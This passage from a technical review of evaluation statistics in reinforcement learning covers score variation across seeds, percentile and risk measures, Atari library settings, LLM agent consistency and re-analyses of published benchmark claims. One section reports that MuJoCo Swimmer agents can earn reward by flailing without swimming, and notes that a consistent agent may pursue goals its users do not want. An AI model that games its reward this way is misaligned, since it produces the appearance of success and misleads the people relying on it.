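To check this impression, the researchers used the Shapiro–Wilk test, at the 5% significance level, to look for evidence that each set of 100 scores did not come from a normal distribution. Only about 32% of the sets passed. If all the distributions had been normal, about 95% would have passed.

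The standard deviation summarises spread well only when the distribution is close to normal. In the pendulum-swingup task, where the agent must swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of the PPO runs failed and scored close to 0, yet a band of one standard deviation around the mean included none of them.

A little arithmetic shows that this was no accident. Suppose a fraction $p$ of runs fail and score 0, while the others all score $S$. The mean is $(1-p)S$ and the standard deviation is $S\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the lower edge of the band is

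$$(1-p)S - S\sqrt{p(1-p)} .$$

When fewer than half of the runs fail ($p < 1/2$), the lower end of the one-standard-deviation band is above 0, so the band leaves out every failed run. With $p = 0.3$ and $S = 800$, the mean is 560, but no run scores near it. The band runs from 193 to 927, which excludes the failed runs and extends well above the best successful one.

### Why the interval shrinks and the variation does not

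A confidence interval gives an even more misleading picture of such results because, as explained earlier, it narrows as runs are added, however much they vary. The reason lies in how averages behave. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and are independent, the sum of $n$ runs has a variance of $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the mean divides the variance by $n^2$, so

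$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} .$$

The standard error is the square root of this, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. It falls as runs are added because lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel out in the average, but $\sigma$ itself depends only on the algorithm and the task. In the pendulum example, about 30% of runs will fail however many the researchers add.

The confidence interval is still the right tool for asking which of two algorithms has the higher mean. Someone who plans to train one agent and use it needs to know how much individual runs vary, because they will get a single run rather than an average over many. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore say that presenting a confidence interval as a measure of variation is a misuse.

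They propose a measure based on percentiles instead. Let $U^{(5)}$ and $U^{(95)}$ be the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs' scores on a task, and let $m$ and $M$ be the lowest and highest possible scores. Their measure, the min-max IPR-90 (IPR stands for inter-percentile range), is

$$\text{IPR-90} = \frac{U^{(95)} - U^{(5)}}{M - m} \times 100\% .$$

In the pendulum example, the 5th percentile is 0 and the 95th is 800. Returns in the Control Suite lie between 0 and 1,000 by design, so the measure is 80%. The researchers suggest a rough target of 5%, the largest value they found in their experiments with supervised learning, such as image classification.

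The MuJoCo tasks have no simple maximum return, so the limits $m$ and $M$ are harder to find. For these tasks, the researchers use the lowest and highest returns observed in any of their own experiments. Another laboratory with a stronger algorithm would have a larger $M$ and get a smaller percentage from the same spread. Values for these tasks are therefore comparable only within one study.

The researchers also change how they draw learning curves. They rank the runs by score and draw the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles in strong colour, with the others faint behind them, so each highlighted curve shows one actual agent. The usual mean curve and shaded band are calculated across all runs at each time step. When some runs learn and others never do, the mean curve falls between the two groups and has a shape that no run followed.

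### Low variation among failed runs

Tanaka and Mahmood applied their measure to four algorithms on the Control Suite, again with 100 runs per task. Two of them, TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2, learn a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. Averaged over 21 tasks, the IPR-90 was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 12% for TD-MPC and 18% for TD-MPC2. TD-MPC was the most consistent and used a twentieth of PPO's training steps, but its IPR-90 was still more than twice the 5% target.

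Late learning does not explain the differences. When the researchers counted only the last 100,000 steps of each run, the figures were 33%, 25%, 11% and 17%.

They had to leave 27 of the 48 tasks out of this comparison because, on each one, at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000. TD-MPC's did so on 17 tasks. Runs that all fail have very similar scores, so an algorithm that never learns the task gets a low IPR-90. A low IPR-90 is therefore good only if the median score is high, and the researchers report the two together.

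They took the same precaution when they tested whether normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a standard scale, makes training more consistent. Normalisation generally reduced the variation or raised the scores for PPO, but for SAC the variation mostly stayed the same or grew.

The measure works best with many runs, since there is a 77% chance that five runs will include none from the worst 5% of outcomes. Tanaka and Mahmood argue that percentiles still describe five observed runs more faithfully than a standard deviation does, but they accept that the method is less suited to expensive training, such as that of large language models.

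A narrow confidence interval from a few runs is weak evidence that those runs were enough. In its seed study, *CRAX* trained every method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The intervals narrowed on average as seeds were added, but on two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree and later runs gave different results. These tasks were Reacher Reach, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, and Point Push, in which the agent pushes a block to a goal. On the hardest tasks, the interval's half-width was still about 30% of the mean at 20 seeds, because training occasionally produced an agent that had learned nothing useful.

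### Atari settings that change the task

More seeds do not help compare two papers that tested their agents on different problems under the same name. Castro argues in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) that this happens regularly with Atari games. Researchers describe their algorithms mathematically, as if the agent dealt directly with the game's states and rewards, but a software library sits between the agent and the game. The library's options change what the agent observes, which actions it can take and when an episode ends.

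Two of these options affect the images the agent sees. Frame skipping repeats each chosen action for several frames, normally four. Frame stacking gives the network several recent images at once, also normally four, so that it can tell which way a ball is moving. Castro trained DQN on five games with different values of each option, using five seeds per setting, and the learning curves changed considerably.

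Another option ends the episode whenever the player loses a life, even if the game would continue. Rewards after an episode ends don't count, so the agent learns to treat losing one life as losing the game. Castro found that this option also had a large effect on DQN's performance. It is off by default in the libraries Dopamine and Gymnasium, and on by default in CleanRL and StableBaselines3. Two researchers who both use "DQN with default settings" may therefore train agents on different tasks without realising it.

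Libraries also differ from the original games in the actions they allow. An Atari joystick with its button allows 18 actions, but most libraries remove those that have no separate effect, which leaves eight in Phoenix. Restoring the redundant actions changes how hard the game is to learn. Most researchers also clip each reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so the agent cannot distinguish an event worth 1 point from one worth 1,000. The published score counts both in full, which means that training often uses a proxy reward even when the game has an official score.

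The choice of games can determine which algorithm scores higher. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, an algorithm that adds several improvements to DQN, on different subsets of the Atari games. He used the interquartile mean of human-normalised scores over five seeds, and the ranking of the two algorithms changed from one subset to another.

Chance differences between seeds are not enough to explain this. Tanaka and Mahmood compared the same two algorithms with 100 runs on each of five games, which other researchers had selected because results on them predict results on the full set. On a scale from the lowest to the highest possible score, Rainbow's 5th-percentile run averaged 49% and DQN's 95th-percentile run averaged 28%, so even a bad run of Rainbow usually beats a good run of DQN. That settles the comparison for these five games, but running more seeds on them would not show how the algorithms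 compare on the others.

The ranking of algorithms can also change from one simulated robot to another. In the experiments by Henderson and colleagues, DDPG had the highest average return of the four algorithms on HalfCheetah (5,037) and the lowest on Hopper (1,632). A paper that reported only the HalfCheetah results would have made DDPG look like the best of the four.

Castro makes six recommendations:

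- State exactly how the code corresponds to the mathematical description of the task.
- Report the discount factors used in training and in evaluation, and use the same evaluation discount for every algorithm compared.
- State the length of training and explain why it suits the research question.
- Name the games used for tuning and those used for evaluation, ideally with no overlap, and compare algorithms only on the evaluation games.
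- Rely less on averages over many games, and analyse games individually.
- Prefer benchmarks that are well understood, varied and easy to extend, and that nobody designed to suit a particular experiment.

The first and fifth of these are based directly on his experiments. He ran only five seeds per setting, so the size of each effect is uncertain, but readers need to know the settings even if the effects are half as large as they appear.

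### A training setting that reverses a ranking

Tuning can change a ranking even when the task stays the same. The methods in *CRAX* must maximize reward while keeping a separate cost, such as time spent in hazardous areas, below a limit. In one set of experiments on Point Push, FOCOPS scored about 50 points, while three methods built on PPO scored between 25 and 34. Lowering PPO's clipping limit from 0.3 to 0.1, which allows smaller changes in each update, raised all three to about 81, above FOCOPS, with costs still close to the limit.

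FOCOPS does not use clipping, so this change could not help it. But in a second set of experiments with longer training, changing one of its own settings raised its reward from 53 to 71. The ranking of the methods and the gaps between them therefore depend on how much effort the researchers put into tuning each one. These experiments used three seeds per setting, on one of the two tasks where three seeds had agreed by luck, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Still, a rise of about 50 points in three different methods is unlikely to be due to chance.

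Both *CRAX* and the comparison of PPO with TRPO show why a new algorithm often seems to beat older ones. Its inventors know it well and tune it carefully, but they run the older algorithms with default settings chosen for other tasks.

### Three seeds of a language model

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) met the same difficulty with a much larger network in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where they trained language models to reason in Greek. The relevant runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, rather than reinforcement learning. They are still a useful comparison because the researchers recorded several aspects of behaviour as well as the score.

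Researchers spent weeks comparing training texts and methods, and built five new collections of text to try to raise the score on a Greek reasoning test. Then they trained one version of a model with about 35 billion parameters three times, changing only the seed, which determined the starting values of the added weights and the order of the training examples. The model always chose its most probable next word during testing, so the test added no randomness. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

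The 7.7-point gap was larger than every effect of data or method they had measured from single runs, so they withdrew five conclusions. They estimated that confirming even the largest of these effects would take about 11 seeds per version, which was more than they could run. With only three runs, the size of the variation is also very uncertain. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

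The result also limits what we can conclude from the small variation Tanaka and Mahmood found in supervised learning. Their supervised experiments used established tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, and fine-tuning a large model can evidently be less stable.

Some behaviour hardly changed between the three runs. The models reasoned in Greek throughout, and the median length of their reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words. But they failed to give the answer in the requested form on 10%, 41% and 3% of questions. The run with 41% was the one that scored 68.7, so its low score may reflect a failure to follow instructions as well as poorer reasoning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could see this only because they counted these failures separately. Their figures also show that a behaviour measure is not necessarily more stable than a score, so it needs repeated runs too.

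### Consistent training and unwanted behaviour

If a laboratory publishes its code and settings, trains each agent 100 times and shows every run, its readers will know how reliably the algorithm earns reward on that task, but they may still be wrong about what the agents do.

Henderson and colleagues found a clear example in Swimmer, a MuJoCo task in which a jointed body should propel itself through a fluid. An agent can settle into curling up and flailing without really swimming, which earns a return of about 130. In the same experiments, TRPO averaged 214, PPO 107, ACKTR 50 and DDPG 31, so flailing earns more than the average return of three of the four algorithms. Its learning curve also rises and levels off just as it would for an agent that had learned to swim.

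If all 100 seeds produced agents that flailed, the confidence interval would be narrow and the IPR-90 close to zero. Henderson and colleagues published video replays of the policy and recommended that researchers show agents in action as well as report their returns.

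## Experiments that replay one trained policy many times

Someone who has trained an agent has one policy and wants to know what it will do each time they use it. The spread between training runs no longer matters much to them. Researchers study the policy's behaviour by running it many times, which takes far less compute than training new agents.

Flageat and colleagues list other reasons why the returns differ, besides random starts and chance in the environment or the policy's choices. A robot's sensors may measure the surroundings inaccurately, and its motors may not carry out an action exactly. Noise can also affect the reward signal or the network's weights.

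Noise makes one policy less consistent than another only when it affects them differently. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) gives the example of a sensor that measures performance with the same random error for every policy. Every policy's returns then have the same spread, so choosing a different policy cannot reduce it. Random starting positions can affect policies differently, because one policy may recover from an awkward start while another falls over. Only in such cases might there be a choice between a higher average return and a more consistent policy.

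### Ten agents per game, 100 games per agent

Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, say they were the first to study how much the performance of individual trained agents varies. They trained agents on five Atari games with three algorithms (A2C, ACKTR and PPO), using ten seeds for each combination. Each of the 150 agents then played its game 100 times. The scores varied even though the games did not include sticky actions, which would have added randomness.

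On Breakout, one set of ten agents averaged 209.3 points with a standard error of only 3.2, but their scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the game's first level. The standard error probably comes from all 1,000 games, in which case single games had a standard deviation of about 100 points (3.2 × √1,000).

The A2C agents averaged 2,425 on Q\*bert, but this was one of their least common scores. Individual agents had two typical scores, one on each side of the average. ACKTR and PPO agents did not show this pattern, so the game alone probably does not cause it. On Space Invaders, two peaks appeared only when the researchers pooled the ten agents' scores, which suggests that some agents were better than others. So although the pooled distributions for the two games look alike, a user might solve the problem on Space Invaders by choosing a different seed, while on Q\*bert any of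 these agents will sometimes do badly.

In another set, all ten agents had similar distributions. A researcher who played only a few games with each might have concluded that some seeds were better, when the difference was due to luck in the games.

Variation also makes it harder to pick the best agent. Suppose one agent averages 200 points with a standard deviation of 20, and another averages 150 with a standard deviation of 100. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 games will be about 250 for the first agent and 400 for the second, so choosing by highest score picks the worse agent. Choosing by average score is safer, but the winner's average probably still overstates its true average a little. Clary and colleagues recommend correcting for this, for instance by sampling the winner's scores again. They also recommend publishing the whole distribution of scores for a few seeds.

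### A robot that burns the eggs

Flageat and colleagues imagine a robot that cooks breakfast. Policy A makes an excellent breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 15%, or about once a week. Policy B makes a slightly worse breakfast every day. Both have the same expected return, as the first two parcel robots did, but most users would probably prefer B.

The researchers measure a policy's reproducibility by the spread of its returns. Their main measure is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which the paper sometimes calls the "mean" absolute deviation, although the formula uses medians:

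$$\text{MAD} = \text{median}\big(\,|R_i - \text{median}(R)|\,\big).$$

Here $R_i$ is the return of rollout $i$. Half of the rollouts lie within one MAD of the median. To compare policies, the researchers use a lower confidence bound,

$$\text{LCB} = P - \alpha\,\sigma ,$$

where $P$ is the average return, $\sigma$ is the MAD, and $\alpha$ is a number that the user chooses. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the ordinary average. Despite its name, the bound does not express uncertainty about the average, and the penalty does not shrink as rollouts are added.

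They chose the MAD because a few extreme rollouts hardly affect it, but this makes it a poor fit for their own example. Suppose a perfect breakfast scores 100, burnt eggs score 0, and policy B scores 85 every day. Policy A's median is 100, and 85% of its rollouts score exactly that, so its MAD is 0. Policy B's MAD is also 0, so both lower bounds are 85 whatever the value of $\alpha$. The standard deviations differ, at 36 for A and 0 for B. In practice A's good breakfasts would vary a little, but the MAD would then reflect only those small differences, not the burnt eggs.

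### The Ant robot and the choice of α

The researchers tested their measures on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah. They trained four algorithms with ten seeds each and ran each trained policy for 256 rollouts. Two of the algorithms, SAC and TD3, learn from the reward at each step. The third, an evolution strategy called ES, tries many random variations of the network's weights and shifts the weights towards those with high returns. The researchers added a fourth, R-ES, which works like ES but gives equal weight to a high average return and a low standard deviation over 32 rollouts.

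There were five noise settings. One had only the standard random starts, and the others added noise to the actions, observations, rewards or network weights. The noise was the same in training and testing. With random starts alone, the results for Ant were:

| Algorithm | Average return | MAD | LCB with MAD, α = 2,000 | LCB with standard deviation, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7,269 | 1.70 | 3,646 | 5,722 |
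| TD3 | 4,796 | 0.74 | 2,394 | 3,199 |
| ES | 5,306 | 0.31 | 4,627 | 5,202 |
| R-ES | 5,156 | 0.11 | 4,865 | 5,115 |

SAC leads R-ES by 2,113 points on average return but trails by 1,219 on the lower bound with the MAD. The penalty is roughly 2,000 × 1.70 = 3,400 points for SAC and 2,000 × 0.11 = 220 for R-ES. (Subtracting these does not give exactly the values in the table, because each entry is an interquartile mean over ten seeds.)

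We can read $\alpha$ as the number of points of average return that a user would give up to reduce the spread by one point. SAC's average return is 2,113 points higher than that of R-ES and its MAD is 1.59 points higher, so the ranking changes at about 2,113 / 1.59 ≈ 1,330. Half of SAC's rollouts typically fall within about two points of a median above 7,000, so few users would give up 2,113 points to reduce the spread further.

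R-ES compares better with SAC when spread is measured by the standard deviation instead of the MAD. The last column implies a standard deviation of about 770 points for SAC and about 20 for R-ES. SAC's standard deviation is more than 400 times its MAD, whereas for a bell curve the ratio is about 1.5. This suggests that most of SAC's rollouts are almost identical and a few go badly wrong, which is the burnt-egg pattern. With the standard deviation, R-ES overtakes SAC at an $\alpha$ of about 2.8, which a cautious user might reasonably choose. At $\alpha = 2$, SAC still leads by 5,722 to 5,115.

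A suitable $\alpha$ therefore depends on the scale of the spread measure. For Ant, the researchers use 2,000 with the MAD, 20 with the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) and 2 with the standard deviation. For HalfCheetah, where the MADs are between 100 and 280, they use 200 with the MAD. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change the suitable $\alpha$, because the average and these measures of spread would all grow tenfold, but it would if the penalty used the variance, which would grow a hundredfold. The researchers note that $\alpha$ is easier to interpret if performance and spread are first rescaled to the same range.

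The paper leaves the choice of $\alpha$ to practitioners, who know how much harm a bad rollout would do. Training doesn't use $\alpha$, so they can look at all the results before choosing it. But a researcher can also try different values until a favoured algorithm wins. Plotting the scores over a range of values, as the paper does, makes this harder to hide. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (2024) instead proposes algorithms that use a preference the user sets before the search begins.

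Sometimes there is no trade-off between average return and spread. When Ant's observations were noisy, the evolution strategies ES and R-ES averaged about 4,600 points with far smaller MADs than SAC and TD3, which averaged near zero. Low spread can also mean that a policy fails consistently. With noisy weights, R-ES had a MAD of 0.00 on Ant but an average return of only 6.

The paper concludes that evolution strategies (ES) produce more reproducible policies. Its MADs support this in all five settings for Ant, but not for HalfCheetah, where plain ES had a slightly larger MAD than SAC when starts were random (154 against 151) and a much larger one when weights were noisy (200 against 126).

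### Measuring the worst rollouts

Chan and colleagues deal with rare failures by measuring risk separately from spread. For spread they use the interquartile range. For risk they use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. In the breakfast example, the 5% CVaR is 0 for policy A and 85 for policy B. They apply both ideas at three levels:

| Level | Spread | Risk |
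|---|---|---|
| Within one training run | Interquartile range of the changes between test points | Average of the worst drops between test points, and of the worst falls from an earlier peak |
| Between training runs | Interquartile range across runs, after smoothing | Average final return of the worst runs |
| Between rollouts of one policy | Interquartile range of the returns | Average return of the worst rollouts |

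They trained five algorithms on a set of MuJoCo tasks, with 30 runs per task, and played 30 rollouts with each final policy. SAC and TD3 had the best median returns, but both did relatively poorly on measures of spread and risk across rollouts. SAC did so despite beating TD3 on every measure of reliability during training, so reliable training does not guarantee consistent returns from the final policy. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had a higher median score than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. Both algorithms build on DQN.

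These comparisons use average ranks over tasks, so they do not show how large the differences are. Estimating CVaR also takes many rollouts, because with only 30, the worst 5% is just one or two episodes.

### Whether the task asks for consistency

One objection to all risk-averse scores is that they favour consistency, which the task doesn't require. The task's designers chose a reward, and an agent that earns more of it on average is better at the task. A score with an adjustable $\alpha$ adds the evaluator's preference, so two evaluators can rank the same policies differently.

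But judging a policy by its plain average also implies a preference, as Majumdar and Pavone (2017) point out in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*. It implies indifference to risk, which they think is rarely justified by more than mathematical convenience when risk matters. They doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. Judging a policy only by its worst case is no better, since a car that must never crash could never be driven.

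Designers cannot always solve this by changing the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that has an even chance of earning 11 or nothing. The second has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would choose the first. Economists model this preference with a utility function in which each extra point adds less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no reward based only on the current state and action can reproduce such a function over all possible episodes. As in the earlier example of a penalty on variance, the best choice may depend on what the agent has already earned.

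Designers can get around the theorem by adding past rewards to the state, as Bowling and colleagues suggest, or by tailoring the reward to an environment they know completely. If they do neither, whoever evaluates the policies still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The objection is stronger against particular formulas. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with costs, which we can turn into returns by subtracting each cost from 10. In four equally likely conditions, one policy earns 9, 8, 7 and 6, and another earns 8, 8, 7 and 6. The first policy earns more in one condition and the same in the other three, but they show that a penalty on the variance can favour the second. The lower confidence bound can also favour the second policy. The first has an average of 7.5 and a MAD of 1, and the second has an average of 7.25 and a MAD of 0.5, so with $\alpha = 1$ their bounds are 6.5 and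 6.75.

This happens because the MAD penalises unusually good results as well as bad ones. CVaR depends only on the worst results, so it never gives a better score to a policy that does worse in some conditions and no better in any. It is therefore the safer choice for a user worried about rare failures, although the user still has to decide how many of the worst rollouts to include. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning a suitable risk measure from the choices people make in the same kind of situation.

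### Steady returns with changing behaviour

A policy can earn the same return in every rollout and still behave differently each time. Flageat and colleagues again use the example of a kitchen robot that fetches ingredients. If the robot always takes the same path, people can learn to keep out of its way. A robot that picks a new path each day may do the job equally well but is more likely to run into someone.

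To measure this, the researchers describe each rollout by the average time each foot spends on the ground, which gives four numbers for Ant and two for HalfCheetah. No value of these numbers is better than another, so they calculate the distance between every pair of rollouts (32,640 pairs for 256 rollouts) and take the MAD of those distances.

On Ant, the results resembled those for returns, and R-ES behaved consistently even though its training rewarded consistency only in returns. On HalfCheetah, the behaviour of ES was much less consistent. The researchers also described behaviour by listing every state in the episode, and by this measure both evolution strategies looked less consistent than under the first description. Part of the difference may come from timing, because two rollouts with the same gait would look far apart if one were half a step behind the other.

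Taking the MAD of the distances also brings back the earlier problem. Suppose a robot uses one gait in 70% of its rollouts and another in 30%, and repeats each gait exactly. About 42% of pairs of rollouts then have different gaits (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and the other 58% have a distance of 0. Both the median distance and the MAD are therefore 0, so the robot appears perfectly consistent. The average distance would be above 0 and reveal the second gait.

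Researchers now compare repeated runs of language-model agents in a similar way. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and arranging a meeting with its sender. The models used simulated tools that always gave the same response to the same request. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the details the models entered into them. The models completed 90% of runs correctly where the similarity of tool sequences was at least 0.90, compared with 61% elsewhere. Consistency in the details had no significant link with success, so some variation in behaviour seems harmless. The link between consistent tool sequences and success may partly reflect the tasks, since an unclear request could cause both varied behaviour and mistakes.

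In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and ran each task five times. Their consistency score is $(2p-1)^2$, averaged over all tasks, where $p$ is the share of successful runs on a task. An agent with a 50% success rate scores 1 if it solves the same half of the tasks on every run, but close to 0 if it solves every task half of the time and there are enough runs. Consistency was low even in recent models. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

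Rabanser and colleagues warn that a consistent agent may still pursue goals its users do not want, as with the parcel robot that never delivers anything.

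## Re-analyses and surveys of published scores

Most of the evidence so far comes from new training runs or new test episodes. Some researchers instead re-examine published work by recalculating comparisons with better statistics, retesting released models, or counting what papers report and leave out. Their work shows whether chance and inconsistent methods have changed conclusions that other researchers had accepted.

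### The Atari 100k case study

The best-known work of this kind is *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), and many later papers have adopted its statistics. Its main example was Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent only 100,000 steps of training, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. Papers usually averaged an algorithm's human-normalised scores over its runs on each game, then compared algorithms by the median of the 26 averages. Most used three or five runs.

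The researchers trained five published algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on every game, along with a second version of DrQ that used standard exploration settings. They also ran DER another 100 times per game to check the statistics. In total, the 18,200 runs took the equivalent of at least 2,400 days on one graphics processor. To imitate a small study, they drew a few of the 100 runs at random, for example five, and calculated the median. They repeated this 100,000 times.

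The medians varied widely from one imitation study to the next. Some published medians, such as CURL's, were well above what an average study would find, while DER's was below it. OTR scored higher than DER in the published figures, but the larger sample suggests that DER may be the better algorithm. A reliable comparison of medians on this benchmark took closer to 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough.

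A small number of runs also biases the median, so averaging over many studies doesn't remove the error. Suppose an algorithm always scores 0.2 on one game and 0.3 on another, and on a third it scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true averages are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.3. A study with one run per game finds a median of 0.2 half of the time and 0.3 the other half, or 0.25 on average. For SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, compared with a lead of 0.08 over the second version of DrQ.

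### Reporting the best of several measurements

Some of the errors came from inconsistent scoring rather than too few runs. CURL's published score was the highest of ten tests taken during training, while DER's was its score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, its result was far above CURL's published score. Under equal conditions DER was the better algorithm, although the literature had ranked CURL higher.

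SUNRISE, another algorithm, also benefited from taking a maximum, though less obviously. Its published score for each game came from the best of eight configurations, each run three times. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this selection with DER by adding a setting that had no effect, and this alone reproduced much of SUNRISE's published advantage.

Tuning a setting that has no effect can still raise the reported score, because the highest of several noisy averages gets reported. If the scores of single runs are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, averages of three runs have a standard deviation of $0.58\sigma$. The highest of eight such averages is expected to be about 1.42 of those standard deviations above the true mean, so the reported score rises by about $0.8\sigma$ without any improvement in performance.

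Some researchers defend reporting the maximum because a user could also train several agents and keep the best. Agarwal and colleagues reply that this describes a different algorithm, one that trains $N$ agents and keeps the best. A fair test of that algorithm would repeat the whole procedure several times and count the computation used to train all $N$ agents.

### The interquartile mean

Few laboratories have the computing power for 100 runs per game. Five runs on each of 50 Atari games, with the usual 200 million frames, take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for statistics that are more informative with three to ten runs.

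Their main choice was the interquartile mean, which they calculate by pooling the normalised scores of all runs on all tasks before dropping the lowest and highest quarters. Suppose two runs on each of four games give the scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.0, 1.2 and 8.0. Three summaries of these eight numbers are:

- Mean: 11.2 / 8 = 1.4.
- Median: (0.3 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.35.
- Interquartile mean: (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.475.

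The mean suggests an agent well above the human reference of 1, but seven of the eight scores are below 1.4. The mean is high because of a single score of 8.0. If that score were 80, the mean would be 10.4 and the other two summaries would stay the same. The median has the opposite weakness, since it depends only on the two middle scores. If the three lowest scores all dropped to 0, the median would still be 0.35, but the interquartile mean would fall to 0.425.

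On Atari 100k, the interquartile mean gave much narrower confidence intervals than the median and detected a given improvement with far fewer runs. It was also less biased. For SPR, going from three runs to 100 changed the expected interquartile mean by 0.006, compared with 0.05 for the median.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 1. A score above the target has a shortfall of 0. For the eight scores above, the shortfalls are 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0, 0 and 0, so the gap is 0.5. This measure suits someone who wants an agent to be competent at every game and does not care how far it exceeds human play on a few.

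### The stratified bootstrap

Any of these summaries would come out differently with new runs, so it needs a confidence interval. There is no simple formula for the interquartile mean of several games, but a computer can estimate the interval by resampling the runs that the researchers already have:

1. For each task, draw as many scores as there were runs, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
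2. Calculate the interquartile mean of all the drawn scores.
3. Repeat both steps many times. Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000 repetitions.
4. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results as the 95% confidence interval.

The method is called stratified because it resamples each task separately, so every task keeps its weight. It works with few runs because it combines evidence from all the tasks. For example, three runs on each of 26 games give 78 scores, as Agarwal and Castro (2021) explain in *RLiable*, a blog post that introduces their free software.

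To check the method, Agarwal and colleagues drew small sets from their 200 runs of DER and counted how often the interval from a set contained the value for all 200. With ten runs per game, the 95% intervals for the median and the interquartile mean contained that value about 95% of the time. With three runs, they were too narrow. Intervals for single games were less reliable, and for many games they contained the value less than 95% of the time even with 30 runs.

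The interval covers uncertainty about the runs but not about the games. When the researchers also resampled the games, to estimate how an algorithm might score on a different set of similar games, the intervals became much wider, as Castro's changing rankings would suggest.

### Performance profiles and failed runs

A performance profile shows the whole distribution of scores. For every possible score $\tau$, it plots the share of runs that scored higher:

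$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau] ,$$

where $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on task $m$, and the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. For the eight scores above, the profile is 7/8 at $\tau = 0$, 5/8 at 0.25, 3/8 at 0.5, 2/8 at 1 and 1/8 at 2. The median is the point where the curve crosses one half. If no score is negative, the area under the curve is the mean.

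If one algorithm's curve lies above another's everywhere, it has the better distribution by any reasonable summary. In practice the curves often cross. On the full Atari benchmark, IQN had a larger share of runs than Rainbow above every score of 2 or more, but a smaller share above lower scores. Summaries can therefore rank the two differently depending on how much weight they give to high and low scores.

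Profiles also help with the main objection to the interquartile mean, which is that it can hide failed runs. If an algorithm scored 0 on six of the 26 games, the calculation would discard all of those runs with the rest of the lowest quarter. This also happens on a single task. In the earlier pendulum example, 30% of runs scored 0 and the others 800. With 100 runs, the interquartile mean drops 25 of the 30 failures and averages the other five with 45 scores of 800, which gives 720. The ordinary mean is 560. If exactly a quarter of the runs had failed, the interquartile mean would have been 800, the same as if no runs had failed.

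In *Position*, a paper on the limits of benchmarking, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) use the ordinary mean partly for this reason. They argue that anyone looking for an algorithm that works reliably on each problem needs a measure that includes the worst runs. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing the interquartile mean with a profile, not as a complete description on its own. In the pendulum example, the profile would drop to 70% immediately above 0 and stay there until 800, making the failures obvious. They also suggest separately reporting the average of the lowest quarter, which is 0.05 for the eight scores.

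This answers the objection as long as papers print the profile. But a profile combines all tasks, so a large share of zeros might come from a few games that the agent never learns or from occasional failures on every game. A user would respond differently to each case, and would need results for individual games to know which one applies.

### The probability of improvement

Agarwal and colleagues estimate the probability that a run of algorithm X beats a run of algorithm Y on a randomly chosen task. For each task, they compare every run of X with every run of Y and count 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. They divide the total by the number of pairs, then average over tasks. If X scores 3, 5 and 6 on a task and Y scores 2, 4 and 5, X wins six of the nine pairs and ties one, so the result for that task is 6.5 / 9 ≈ 0.72.

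Probability of improvement ignores the size of each win, so an algorithm that is 1% better on every task can score as well as one that is 100% better. A value of 0.6 means that a run of X beats a run of Y about 60% of the time, averaged over tasks, not that there is a 60% chance that X is truly better. If the confidence interval excludes 0.5, X almost certainly wins more often than it loses. An algorithm that raised the average on every task by 0.36 standard deviations would have a probability of improvement of only about 0.6, even after a million runs.

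### Published comparisons that failed

Agarwal and colleagues applied these statistics to several benchmarks, mostly using individual scores that the original researchers had supplied.

| Benchmark | Published comparison | Result of the re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k | CURL beats DER | DER is better when both use the same scoring method |
| Atari 100k | OTR beats DER | DER may be better |
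| Atari, 200 million frames | M-IQN beats Rainbow | The confidence intervals overlap heavily |
| Atari, 200 million frames | C51 is far better than DQN | The intervals overlap when DQN uses a newer optimiser, Adam |
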